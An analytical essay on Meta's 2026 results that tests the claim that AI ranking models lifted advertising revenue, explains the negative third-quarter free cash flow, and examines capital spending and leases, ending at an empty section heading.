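Meta had revenue of $181.71 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its fourth-quarter guidance would bring the year's total to $255–258 billion, 27–28% more than the $201 billion of 2025. Meta has given no figure for 2027, but 金融界 reported that it expects AI-driven improvements in advertising and opportunities from new products to support continued strong revenue growth.

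## Testing the claim that AI raised advertising revenue

Meta told investors on its October earnings call that its AI investments were adding revenue by increasing engagement, improving recommendations and earning more from ads, according to 网易's *Meta电话会* (2026), a Chinese report. The claim is plausible because the software that chooses ads affects how much advertisers sell and how much they will pay, but Meta has not said how much revenue AI added. Most of the gains it has published come from individual changes to parts of one app.

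### How an ad reaches a user

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has less than a second to choose from tens of millions of ads. Running its most accurate models on all of them would take too long, so it chooses in stages. A fast retrieval system first narrows the ads to a few thousand, as MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval* describes. Larger ranking models then predict each remaining ad's value to the person and to the advertiser. Even a better ranking model can't select an ad that the retrieval system has discarded.

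The remaining ads compete in the auction, where Meta multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a conversion. If a shop will pay $20 for a sale and the predicted chance of one is 1 in 1,000, it is in effect bidding 2 cents for the impression. Meta also considers how people are likely to react to the ad, so an annoying ad needs a higher bid to win.

Suppose two shoe shops and two bookshops bid on 100,000 ad impressions, half of them shown to runners and half to keen readers. Each shop will pay up to $20 for a sale, and the winner of each auction pays the next-highest bid. Runners buy shoes after 12 of every 10,000 shoe ads, but buy books after 8 of every 10,000 book ads. For readers, the numbers are reversed.

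An old model that doesn't separate runners from readers predicts 10 sales per 10,000 impressions for every ad. All four shops therefore bid 2 cents per impression, and their ads reach runners and readers at random. The 100,000 impressions lead to 100 sales and cost the shops $2,000, or $20 a sale.

A better model can distinguish runners from readers. To show an ad to a runner, each shoe shop now bids 2.4 cents and each bookshop bids 1.6 cents. One shoe shop wins and pays 2.4 cents, because the other shoe shop bid the same amount. Bookshops win the impressions shown to readers at the same price. The same impressions now lead to 120 sales and bring Meta $2,400. Conversions and the price per impression have both risen by 20%, while advertisers still pay $20 per sale.

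The price rises only because similar shops compete. If there were only one shoe shop and one bookshop, the next-highest bid for a runner would be the bookshop's 1.6 cents. The price would fall by 20% even though sales rose by 20%, and each sale would cost the shops only $13.33.

Many advertisers also set a fixed budget and let Meta's software bid for them. If the four shops capped their total spending at $2,000, the better model would bring them 120 sales at an advertising cost of $16.67 each, and Meta would earn nothing extra. Its revenue grows only if better results persuade advertisers to spend more. A 20% gain in conversions can therefore leave Meta's revenue unchanged, raise it by up to 20%, or even reduce it where few advertisers compete.

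### The models that choose ads and posts

According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), the company's early recommendation models relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent people and items so that a computer can compare them. Later models processed each person's past activity as a sequence, so they could take into account what the person had done and in what order.

Meta then built GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model. Its design borrows from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but it learns from how people interact with ads and ordinary posts. Meta trained it on thousands of graphics processors and called it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendations, meaning a general model that supports many narrower ones (Meta, 2025). GEM passes what it learns to the models that choose ads on each part of Facebook and Instagram, according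 to BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions*.

Meta designed Andromeda, the retrieval system, together with the hardware it runs on, which combines Nvidia chips with Meta's own (Meta, 2024). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* that Andromeda can now consider a wider range of products for each business.

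In late 2025 Meta began using models as large as LLMs to choose ads on Instagram. Running them billions of times a day is expensive, so Meta (2026) built the Adaptive Ranking Model, which matches the size of the model to each ad request. In July, Meta (2026) told investors about its Generative Recommender, which uses LLMs to consider ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best match, rather than scoring every possible ad separately. Hutchinson reports that GenRecs, apparently the same system, can place new ads that few people have seen.

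Meta is making similar changes to the systems that choose unpaid posts and videos. These changes affect advertising indirectly, because people who stay longer see more ads. On Facebook, a generative system now supplies about half of the short videos (Reels) and about a quarter of the feed posts that don't come from friends, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the October call.

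### The gains Meta has reported

The table lists gains that Meta has reported since mid-2025. The GEM result comes from BestMediaInfo, and the other results up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Meta's earnings calls. For the third quarter of 2026, the video results come from 东方财富网, and the last two rows come from EconoTimes.

| Change | Quarter | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Q2 2025 | About 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed |
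| New ad-ranking model | Q3 2025 | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram, in testing |
| Merged models in Andromeda | Q3 2025 | 14% higher "ads quality" on Facebook |
| LLMs that infer user preferences | Q2 2026 | 1% more conversions on Instagram for actions in advertisers' apps, in early pilots |
| New models of user behaviour, combined with GEM | Q2 2026 | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
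| More relevant Reels on Instagram | Q3 2026 | Over 4% more time watching Reels |
| Generative retrieval on Facebook | Q3 2026 | 1% more time watching Reels |
| Advice from the AI business assistant | Q3 2026 | Nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost each, and 9% more ad spending |
| Muse models that analyse content | Q3 2026 | Better results at over 80% lower unit cost, in offline tests |

The largest conversion gain, 15.7%, came in the second quarter, not the third, according to Hutchinson's quotation from Meta's 28 October announcement. Meta repeated the figure there, a week after its third-quarter results. The figure also combines several changes. Conversions rose 15.7% and clicks rose 8.3%, so each click became about 7% more likely to lead to a conversion (1.157 ÷ 1.083). That would fit a system that had improved at finding buyers as well as people who click.

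### What a randomised experiment can show

Internet companies usually measure such changes by experiment. They assign some users at random to a new model, leave the rest on the old one and compare the results. With enough users, the two groups are nearly alike except for the model, so a clear difference in conversions is good evidence that the model caused it. Meta probably tested most of its ranking changes this way, but on the July call it gave only percentages and did not describe the tests.

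Even a well-run experiment can overstate a new model's effect on revenue, because the same advertisers' budgets pay for ads shown to users with the model and users without it. Suppose a shop spends $100 a day on ads, and half of users have the new model. The model finds buyers more easily, so $55 goes to that half and $45 to the other. Revenue looks 22% higher with the new model, but when Meta gives it to everyone, the shop still spends $100. A company can avoid this error by giving each half a separate budget.

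An experiment on one change also can't measure the combined effect of a year of changes. Two improvements that each raise conversions by 3% may produce some of the same extra sales, so adding the two figures would count those sales twice. But seven gains of 2% that don't overlap would compound to 15%, slightly more than the rise in Meta's average ad price over the year. Small AI improvements could therefore explain the whole price rise, but only if they applied across all of Meta's advertising. Most of the gains in the table apply to one app or one kind of ad, and Meta chooses which results to announce.

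An ad also doesn't necessarily cause the conversion that follows it. A shoe shop's regular customer may see its ad and then buy a pair they had already planned to buy. A model that gets better at predicting who will buy may show more ads to such people, which raises the number of recorded conversions without raising the shop's sales. Advertisers can check for this by withholding their ads from a random group and comparing purchases. Meta gave one such figure in July, a 13% "incremental lift" in purchases for the Indian clothing brand Underneat after it adopted Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising tools. This is weak evidence about Meta's millions of other advertisers because it comes from a single advertiser that Meta selected.

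The large revenue figures for Advantage+ can also be misleading, because they include much that advertisers would have spent with Meta anyway. Sales through its fully automated tools rose from a yearly rate of $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to over $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. As a share of Meta's annualized advertising revenue, they rose only from about 30% to 32%.

### The business assistant

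The result for the AI business assistant comes closer to measuring revenue because it includes advertisers' spending. EconoTimes reported that advertisers who used the assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion and increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not.

This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the advertisers chose whether to take the advice. A shop that is expanding, or has just hired someone to manage its ads, is more likely both to follow recommendations and to spend more. Meta can match businesses on size, industry and past spending, but not easily on their plans for next month.

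Research on Facebook ads is a reason to take this problem seriously. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer, Bhargava and colleagues, 2019) used 15 randomised experiments on Facebook to check estimates of ads' effects based on statistical comparisons of people who had and had not seen an ad. The estimates were often wrong, and usually too high, even after the researchers adjusted for detailed data about users. Two of the study's four authors worked at Facebook, so it was not fully independent, but its finding did not make the company's advertising look more effective.

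The assistant's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Suppose a business used to spend $1,000 on ads to get 50 sales, or $20 per sale. If it got 5% more sales at the same cost per sale, it would spend $1,050. If it spent 9% more to get those sales, it would spend $1,090, and each sale would cost almost 4% more. Meta may have measured the two effects over different periods or on different groups of advertisers, or some of the extra spending may have gone to ads that weren't aimed at conversions.

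The result also doesn't prove that the advice made ads work better, because a larger budget buys more conversions by itself. Still, the cost of each conversion did not rise, which is mildly encouraging because advertisers usually reach the easiest customers first and additional sales tend to cost more.

Even if the advice caused all the extra spending, its effect on Meta's revenue would depend on how many advertisers used it. If those advertisers accounted for a tenth of advertising revenue, or $6.3 billion in the quarter, their extra 9% would be worth about $0.5 billion, or 4% of the year's growth in advertising revenue. The contribution would be smaller if they spent some of that money outbidding other advertisers for the same impressions. Meta could get a firmer answer by offering the assistant to a random half of eligible businesses and comparing all the businesses in the two halves,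 including those that ignored the advice.

### The offline test of Muse models

Meta uses AI to work out what posts, videos and ads are about so that its recommendation systems can match them to people. By July it was running every public Reel and feed post on Instagram through an LLM, and it had begun using its Muse models for some of this work in the second quarter. Finance chief Susan Li said in October that these models had done better than the earlier systems in offline tests on material from Instagram, Threads, Facebook and advertising, while costing over 80% less per unit (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026).

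An offline test runs a model on stored material rather than in the live apps. Researchers might have the old and new models label the same 10,000 videos, compare the results with labels that people have checked, and record the computing cost. The test can show which model is more accurate and which costs less to run, but not whether better labels lead people to watch longer or buy more, because it doesn't change which videos users see.

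The lower unit cost may not reduce Meta's total bill either. At a fifth of the old cost, Meta could analyse five times as much material for the same money, and it said in July that it was working to extend LLM analysis to more of Facebook. That might be a sensible use of the saving, but Meta's accounts would not show lower costs. The unit cost presumably also excludes the cost of developing the Muse models.

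### Other explanations for the growth

In October, Li attributed the additional impressions to more users, higher engagement and changes in the number of ads people see. She attributed the higher prices to better ad performance and a stronger economy than a year earlier. Growth in cheaper regions and formats held the average price down, as it had in 2025. Li did not say how much each cause contributed.

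Exchange rates explain almost none of the growth in advertising revenue. Advertising revenue grew 26% both as reported and at constant currency, according to 东方财富网, so the one-point drag that Meta had forecast in July did not occur. Total revenue also grew 26% on both measures. Growth at constant currency therefore slowed slightly from 27% in the second quarter.

A stronger economy is harder to rule out, but it should raise other companies' advertising revenue too. 东方财富网's *AI重塑广告市场效果对比* (2026) reported that Google's search business grew 12% to $63.4 billion in the same quarter. If a stronger economy had lifted both companies by 12%, about 14 percentage points of Meta's growth, worth about $7 billion, would remain unexplained.

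But Google is an imperfect comparison because it also uses AI to select ads, so its 12% includes some of the effect being tested. People may also now ask chatbots some questions instead of using a search engine, which would slow Google's growth for reasons mostly unrelated to advertisers' budgets. The comparison makes it unlikely that the economy explains all of Meta's growth, but it doesn't show that AI explains the rest.

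Some of the rest came from new places to put ads. Meta finished introducing ads on Threads worldwide in the second quarter and was still extending them in WhatsApp's Status section. Both would have added impressions even with Meta's old models. Longer visits also contributed. Time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10% over the year, faster than the roughly 7% rise in ads per daily user across all the apps. The longer visits came partly from AI, since changes to recommendations raised Reels viewing by 4% on Instagram and 1% on Facebook. They also came partly from creators making better videos.

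Zuckerberg argued more generally in July that Meta's advertising business was adding more dollars of revenue each year than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a business that already sells more than $200 billion of advertising a year adds a lot of revenue at any healthy growth rate, whatever the cause.

Meta's better argument is that ad prices and conversions rose together. Stronger demand alone would have raised the cost of each conversion for advertisers, while better models would have left it about the same. In the second quarter, the average price per ad rose 12%, and Meta reported 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. If both figures described the same ads over the same year, each conversion would have become about 3% cheaper. But the price covers all of Meta's apps, and Meta did not give a baseline for the increase in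 conversions. If Meta published the average cost per conversion every quarter, it would be easier to separate the two explanations, though the figure would still include people who would have bought without seeing an ad.

A long-running experiment would be better still. Meta could leave a random 1% of users on ad models from a year earlier, with a separate share of advertisers' budgets, and compare revenue per person. This would measure the combined effect of a year's changes and rule out the economy as an explanation, since both groups would face the same economic conditions. If the old models earned 10% less, the experiment would cost Meta about $63 million a quarter, which is small compared with its AI spending.

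AI very probably raised advertising revenue, since improvements have appeared in several parts of the advertising system. Each 1% that better models add to that revenue is worth about $0.6 billion a quarter, so AI may well have contributed several billion dollars of the $13 billion in growth. Meta's figures do not support a more exact estimate.

### Ad ranking and frontier models

Even if AI contributed heavily to advertising revenue, that would not show that Meta's spending on frontier models is paying off. Nearly all of the measured gains in advertising come from ranking systems such as GEM and Andromeda, which choose ads. The Muse models, which compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, write, code and carry out tasks for people. Zuckerberg's claim that "our investments are paying off" covers both kinds of system.

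Meta's newest models came out too late to have contributed much to the quarter's advertising revenue. Muse Wonder was released in October, after the quarter ended. The Muse agent had been available only since September, in the United States and Canada, and most people use it for free. Zuckerberg told analysts that it was hard to quantify how much models such as Muse Wonder would help the existing business, according to 东方财富网. Meta had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve its recommendation and advertising systems. Li also said that some newer AI investments would take longer to produce a return, according to 凤凰网's *Meta三季度营收646亿美元超预期，AI投资见效，发行无投票权股票1拆2* (2026).

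Combining the two kinds of spending can hide a poor investment behind a good one. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on ad ranking, which earns an extra $4 billion a year, and $30 billion on frontier models, which earn nothing. Its overall return of 10% a year may look acceptable, even though it could cancel the frontier models and keep the entire $4 billion. Meta does not publish the split investors would need for this calculation. In July, Zuckerberg said only that a substantial amount of Meta's computing capacity goes to training models "to be a leading lab".

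Meta's work on ads partly overlaps with its work on LLMs, however. GEM draws on LLM research, and the same engineers, chips and data centres can serve both. LLM-based agents already help Meta's engineers evaluate content and test ranking changes. Meta is also developing recommendation systems built directly on LLMs, and in July it reported that an early large model was improving predictably as it grew. If that work succeeds, improvements in language models could directly improve Meta's ads.

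So far the measured benefits of LLMs in advertising are small. The July pilot raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1%, and the Muse models' advantage in analysing content comes from offline tests. Even if confirmed, that advantage would not by itself justify building a frontier model. Current AI can identify a video's topic fairly easily, so Meta could use a small model or another company's. To credit its frontier work with higher advertising revenue, Meta would need to show that Muse Wonder improves live ads more than those cheaper alternatives do.

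## Working out why free cash flow turned negative

Even with AI's help in advertising, Meta's third-quarter operating cash flow of $32.79 billion did not cover its capital expenditures of $34.91 billion (Riley, 2026, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*), leaving free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion.

The table shows how the gap opened. The first four rows come from Meta's quarterly releases, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

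| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditures | Free cash flow | Operating cash flow as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 30.00 | 19.37 | 10.62 | 59% |
| Q4 2025 | 36.21 | 22.14 | 14.08 | 60% |
| Q1 2026 | 32.23 | 19.84 | 12.39 | 57% |
| Q2 2026 | 31.86 | 31.08 | 0.78 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | 32.79 | 34.91 | −2.12 | 51% |

Capital expenditures rose by $15.5 billion, or 80%, from a year earlier, while operating cash flow rose by $2.8 billion, or 9%. The increase in capital expenditures explains most of the fall in free cash flow. If capital expenditures had grown only as fast as revenue, by 26%, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion. Free cash flow would also have stayed positive, at about $2.9 billion, if capital expenditures had still risen by 80% but operating cash flow had grown as fast as revenue.

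Most of the drop came in the second quarter, when capital expenditures rose by $11.2 billion from the previous quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that free cash flow was down 91% from a year earlier. Operating cash flow has barely moved in 2026. It was only $0.6 billion higher in the third quarter than in the first, although quarterly revenue was $8.3 billion higher.

### How much of the settlement Meta has paid

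The settlement with the states cut third-quarter operating income by $9.89 billion, but it can explain little of the cash shortfall. A cash flow statement starts from net income and adds back costs that the company has recorded but not yet paid. If a firm agrees to pay $100 in damages but pays only $10 this year, its pre-tax profit falls by $100 and its operating cash flow by $10.

Meta owes the states ten yearly instalments of about $1.27 billion each, if they are equal. It also owes $75 million for the states' legal and investigation costs and about $500 million for privacy claims, according to Rijo. Even if Meta had paid the first instalment and both smaller sums by the end of September, about $1.85 billion in total, free cash flow without those payments would still have been about minus $0.3 billion. Meta had probably paid less than that, because the agreement needed a judge's approval.

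The table below tests this estimate against the rest of Meta's accounts by rebuilding operating cash flow from its parts, assuming that Meta had paid none of the settlement. The 2026 entries for depreciation and share-based compensation are the second-quarter amounts from Meta's July release, which are probably close to those for the third quarter. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 (estimate) |
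|---|---|---|
| Net income | 2.71 | 9.86 |
| Large charge that used no cash | 15.93 (tax) | 9.89 (settlement) |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 4.96 | 6.36 |
| Pay in shares | 5.56 | 7.66 |
| Everything else | 0.84 | −0.98 |
| Operating cash flow | 30.00 | 32.79 |

"Everything else" is what remains after the other rows, mainly changes in unpaid bills and deferred taxes. If Meta had paid the whole $9.89 billion in the quarter, this remainder would have to be about plus $8.9 billion instead of minus $1.0 billion. In the previous four quarters, it was between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion, excluding the first quarter's one-off tax benefit of $8.03 billion. So Meta can't have paid most of the settlement by September, though the estimate is too rough to show whether it paid a first instalment.

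Meta will make further settlement payments in later years, but they are small relative to its operating cash flow. An instalment of $1.27 billion is about 1% of the $133 billion that operations brought in over the last four quarters.

The $25 billion New Mexico privacy penalty could matter far more, but it took no cash from the third quarter because the judge imposed it three weeks after the quarter ended. Paying it in full would use about three-quarters of a typical quarter's operating cash flow. Meta warned in its quarterly filing that it may have to post a bond or other collateral during its appeal, Rijo reported.

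The undisclosed sum Meta set aside for the New Mexico penalty may already be in its third-quarter costs. General and administrative expenses, which include legal costs, were $14.86 billion, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). Excluding the settlement, they were $4.97 billion, up from $3.21 billion in the second quarter excluding that quarter's legal charges. A reserve for the penalty could explain the increase of almost $1.8 billion, but so could other legal costs. A reserve would have lowered profit without using cash.

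### Taxes and the timing of bills

In the first half of 2026, Meta paid $2.0 billion in cash taxes on pre-tax income of $40.5 billion, or only about 5%. Building data centres probably lowered this tax bill through the faster deductions in the 2025 tax law. If Meta slowed its building, it would spend less on capital expenditures but lose some of those deductions.

Lower taxes also hid an earlier slowdown in operating cash flow. In the second quarter, cash taxes fell from $5.10 billion to $1.46 billion, which accounted for more than half of that quarter's 25% growth in operating cash flow. Before tax payments, growth was only 9%, down from 34% in the first quarter. Lower taxes could add little to growth in the third quarter, because Meta had paid only $0.75 billion of tax in the same quarter of 2025.

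Third-quarter tax payments were probably a little higher than a year earlier. In the first half, excluding the one-off benefit, Meta paid about a third of its tax provision in cash. At that rate, it would have paid about $1.1 billion of its $3.14 billion third-quarter provision, lowering operating cash flow by roughly $0.3 billion compared with 2025.

Working capital, the money tied up in short-term bills that customers owe Meta and that Meta owes others, can move larger amounts of cash between quarters. In the second quarter, the amount customers owed rose by $4.40 billion, which held back cash. Meta's accrued expenses, which are costs it has recorded but not paid, rose by $5.93 billion and more than offset this.

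Some of those accrued expenses probably came due in the third quarter. If Meta paid severance as employees left, the job cuts reduced third-quarter cash by up to $1.18 billion, which it had already deducted from second-quarter profit. Some of the second quarter's $2.40 billion of legal charges may also have come due.

On the table's estimates, the remainder was about $1.8 billion worse than in the third quarter of 2025. Without that change, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.3 billion, so the timing of bills and taxes may explain most of the $2.12 billion shortfall. A few large customer payments arriving a week earlier could have kept the figure positive. But timing explains only about a seventh of the $12.7 billion fall since 2025.

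### The fourth quarter

24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026) takes its title from a claim by the market commentator Charlie Bilello. It discusses whether the negative quarter was a one-off, which Meta's guidance makes very unlikely.

Meta's capital expenditures were $85.8 billion in the first three quarters, and it forecasts $135–145 billion for the year. That leaves $49.2–59.2 billion for the fourth quarter, 41–69% more than in the third. For free cash flow to break even, operations would have to bring in the same amount. The most they brought in during one of the last five quarters was $36.2 billion.

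Operating cash flow should rise with holiday revenue. If revenue reaches $74.5 billion, the midpoint of Meta's guidance, operating cash flow would be about $38 billion at the third quarter's rate of 51% of revenue, or about $45 billion at the 60% rate of the fourth quarter of 2025. Free cash flow would then be between minus $4 billion and minus $21 billion, depending also on how much Meta spends within its forecast range. Even at the low end of that range, Meta would need operating cash flow of 66% of revenue to break even.

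Under these assumptions, full-year free cash flow would be between -$10 billion and $7 billion, compared with $43.6 billion in 2025. A first settlement instalment or collateral for the New Mexico appeal could lower it further.

Meta could also spend less than it forecasts, for instance if suppliers deliver late. But last year it spent $72.2 billion, slightly more than the top of its October forecast. During 2026 it has raised the bottom of its forecast range three times, from $115 billion to $135 billion.

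### What free cash flow leaves out

Free cash flow leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares. Meta gave employees shares worth $13.69 billion in the first half of 2026, and at the second-quarter rate the total for nine months would be about $21 billion. The company deducts this amount from profit but adds it back in operating cash flow, because it pays in shares instead of cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since each then owns a smaller part of the company. If Meta had paid the same amount in cash, its free cash flow for the nine months would have been about minus $10 billion instead of plus $11 billion, before any effect on tax.

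Paying employees in shares also uses some cash that free cash flow doesn't count. When employees receive their shares, Meta withholds some and pays the employees' income tax in cash. It spent $4.28 billion on this in the second quarter and $1.35 billion on dividends. Accounting rules classify both as financing payments, so free cash flow excludes them. Subtracting them turns the second quarter's free cash flow of $0.78 billion into minus $4.85 billion, so by this broader measure Meta was already spending more cash than it brought in.

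Free cash flow also excludes purchases of other companies and of stakes in them. In 2025 Meta spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies and $4.2 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets. Together these equalled about half of that year's free cash flow.

The timing of payments can also make free cash flow look higher, because a server reduces it only when Meta pays, which may be after the server arrives. Meta's unpaid supplier bills grew from $8.9 billion to $15.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Bills for day-to-day operations fell slightly, so the increase probably came from equipment and construction work that Meta had received but not yet paid for. Counting that increase as spending would have cut free cash flow for the half-year from $13.2 billion to about $6 billion.

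Leasing makes a bigger difference. If the small firm that earns $400 a year in operating cash flow buys a $500 server, its free cash flow is minus $100. If it rents the server for $110 a year instead, its operating cash flow falls to $290, it has no capital expenditures, and its free cash flow is $290. Renting makes free cash flow $390 higher in the first year, although the firm uses the same server and will pay $550 for it over five years.

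By the end of March, Meta had signed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and with terms of up to 30 years, according to the note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in its SEC filing. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reported that the total had reached $278.99 billion by the end of June and that Meta signed about $68 billion more in July. When a partner builds a data centre for Meta to lease, the construction cost appears in the partner's accounts. Meta's free cash flow falls only as it pays the rent or the finance-lease principal, which can take decades.

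Meta has other non-cancelable contracts, mostly for cloud capacity. Their total value grew from $237.67 billion in March to $349.31 billion in June, and Rijo found $454.52 billion in the filing for September. The September total equals more than three years of operating cash flow at the current rate, and almost none of it has reduced free cash flow yet.

Free cash flow makes Meta look worse than it is in one respect, because it doesn't separate spending on growth from spending on replacing old equipment. Depreciation is a rough guide to the cost of replacement. Subtracting the second quarter's $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation from third-quarter operating cash flow, instead of capital expenditures, leaves about $26 billion. That figure is too high, because Meta's assets have grown quickly and many replacements will cost more than the originals, but it shows how much of the shortfall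 comes from expansion.

### Strain or investment

Some accounts treat the negative figure as a sign of strain. Gerut's headline describes AI spending and legal settlements as putting pressure on profit and free cash flow. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) connects the figure to a filing for shareholders, which says Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Meta bought back $26.2 billion of its shares in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, which suggests that AI spending had begun to crowd out other uses of cash before free cash flow turned negative.

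Meta presents the spending as an investment that will bring in revenue later. In October 2025 it told investors that its computing needs had grown beyond what it expected three months earlier, and that its AI models would create new revenue in the years to come. A company that builds before it sells will have negative free cash flow for a while even if its plan is sound, as the small firm did in its first year.

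The shortfall was also foreseeable in January 2026, when Meta forecast capital expenditures of $115–135 billion for the year after reporting operating cash flow of $115.8 billion for 2025. Unless operating cash flow grew strongly, spending that much would leave free cash flow near or below zero.

Meta had $90.26 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, more than 40 times the third-quarter shortfall, although it had borrowed much of that money. It could have avoided the shortfall by spending 6% less on long-lived assets.

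Meta is becoming less able to slow down. Zuckerberg's argument for building early assumed that the company could pause and grow into its capacity if superintelligence came late. Meta can delay a data centre it owns, but it must pay for non-cancellable leases and cloud contracts even if it doesn't need the capacity. BTW Media points out that a building leased years in advance may not suit the servers Meta later wants to put in it.

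Interpreting the negative free cash flow as investment also depends on operating cash flow rising later, and so far in 2026 it has been flat. This is weak evidence against the plan, since much of the new capacity has yet to open and severance probably lowered the latest figure. But if Meta kept spending at the fourth-quarter rate implied by the midpoint of its guidance, capital expenditures would be about $217 billion a year, and operating cash flow would have to be 63% higher than in the last four quarters to cover them.

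## What the capital spending buys and how it reaches later profits

Most of Meta's capital expenditures go on servers, the data centres that house them and the network equipment that connects them. The mix affects later profits because servers last only a few years, while buildings can last for decades. A billion dollars of servers adds far more to annual depreciation than a billion dollars of buildings. Meta's earnings releases give only total capital expenditures, without splitting them into these categories.

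After depreciation, the value of Meta's property and equipment grew 86% in eighteen months. It was $121.3 billion at the end of 2024 and $176.4 billion a year later. By June 2026 it had reached $225.7 billion, according to Meta's July release.

### Sites, chips and rented capacity

Companies usually give the size of a large data centre as the electricity it can draw, since power limits how many chips can run there. One gigawatt is roughly the average use of 800,000 American homes. On Meta's July earnings call (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026), Zuckerberg described a new 1-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas, which Meta is developing with the investment company BlackRock.

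Zuckerberg had announced two other very large sites in July 2025. He expected Prometheus, in Ohio, to open in 2026 with about 1 gigawatt of capacity, and Hyperion, in Louisiana, to grow to as much as 5 gigawatts over several years. In October 2025 Meta estimated that Hyperion's buildings, power supply, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion, not including the chips.

Nvidia has long been Meta's main supplier of AI chips. In February 2026, Nvidia announced that Meta would install millions more of them, and its rival AMD announced a deal to supply Meta with chips drawing up to 6 gigawatts. Meta also designs its own chips, and Li said in July that this would give the company more flexibility and more leverage over its supply chain. A buyer with a usable chip of its own can bargain harder with Nvidia even if Nvidia still supplies most of its chips.

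Meta also rents capacity from cloud companies. One of them, CoreWeave, disclosed in September 2025 that Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Meta records the rent as an ordinary expense.

In July, Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main causes of higher expenses in the second quarter. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text, so Meta was paying other developers to use their AI while spending heavily to build its own. If its staff could switch to Muse models without losing much, the saving would be a measurable return on the frontier work. Meta has not published how much it paid.

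### What competes for the capacity

Ad ranking, post recommendations, model training and the Muse agent all need computing capacity, and Li said in July that Meta did not have enough. The existing apps and advertising business alone had many profitable uses for more capacity. Training took a substantial share of what Meta had, and the rest had to cover both the existing business and new products. These products include agents that reply to customers on behalf of businesses and an API through which other companies pay to use Meta's models.

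Meta could also sell the capacity itself. Zuckerberg said other companies had offered to buy it at a significant premium over what Meta had paid. An analyst asked why, then, Meta was also renting capacity from others. Zuckerberg answered that demand far exceeded supply everywhere, and that it would be foolish for Meta to sell all its capacity for a quick profit when it could earn more by selling AI services that run on it.

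These offers change the real cost of training a model. Suppose an hour on a chip costs Meta $2 in depreciation and electricity, another company would pay $3 for it, and using it to improve ad ranking would bring in $4. If Meta uses the hour for training instead, it records a cost of $2 but gives up $4. Training is worthwhile only if the model eventually earns more than $4 for each hour spent training it. So if Li is right that the advertising business is short of capacity, frontier models cost Meta some advertising revenue today on top of the money it spends on them.

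Meta's accounts give a rough sign that its computing is shifting towards developing new services. Companies generally record the cost of running a service as cost of revenue and the cost of developing new ones as research and development. In the second quarter, Meta's cost of revenue rose 33% from a year earlier, while research and development rose 67%, to $21.7 billion. Part of the increase in research and development came from pay for AI researchers and from severance, so the figures overstate the shift in computing.

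Muse could also need a lot of computing capacity, because Zuckerberg wants personal agents to work around the clock. In October he said Meta planned to make Muse ten times more efficient in its use of computing within a year, 东方财富网 reported. That would cut the computing needed for each task by up to 90%, but the total would fall only if use grew less than tenfold. About 2.5 million people were using a Muse agent on a given day, based on figures in EconoTimes, and Meta's apps have more than 1,400 times as many daily users. Meta can limit the computing it needs by running most requests on smaller models, which Zuckerberg said in July it intended to do.

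### The 2026 forecast

Meta has changed its forecast of 2026 capital expenditures three times. The table gives each range in billions of dollars and the reason Meta stated in its releases.

| Date | Range | Midpoint | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 115–135 | 125 | More investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business |
| April | 125–145 | 135 | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centre costs for later years |
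| July | 130–145 | 137.5 | None |
| October | 135–145 | 140 | None |

The April increase was the largest, raising the midpoint of the forecast by $10 billion. Meta's wording implies that higher component prices explained more than half of the rise. If so, the company expected to pay over $5 billion more for the same equipment. The rest was for data centres that would open in later years, so it did not add capacity in 2026 either.

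The later changes only raised the bottom of the range. One would expect this as Meta became surer of its costs during the year, but it also means that spending did not stay as low as Meta had thought possible in April. The October range probably surprised few investors. Analysts' average forecast had risen by more than $14 billion between April and the results, to about $140 billion, according to a research note by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that Gerut quotes.

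### What Meta has said about 2027

Meta has given no range for 2027. When an analyst asked in July about public comments that Meta might double its capacity in 2027, Li declined to give a figure and called infrastructure planning "highly dynamic". In October the company was still preparing its 2027 budget. EconoTimes reported that Meta said it would keep investing substantially in its established business and AI.

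The evidence points to higher capital expenditures in 2027 than in 2026. Li said in July that Meta was aiming for as much capacity as possible in both years. If Meta kept spending at the fourth-quarter rate implied by its guidance, the 2027 total would be about $217 billion. That is a poor forecast, because a single quarter can include large deliveries that do not recur, and Meta could rent more of its capacity, which would not count as capital expenditures. Still, spending would have to slow markedly from its late-2026 rate for the 2027 total to fall back to $140 billion.

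### How $30 billion of servers reaches profit

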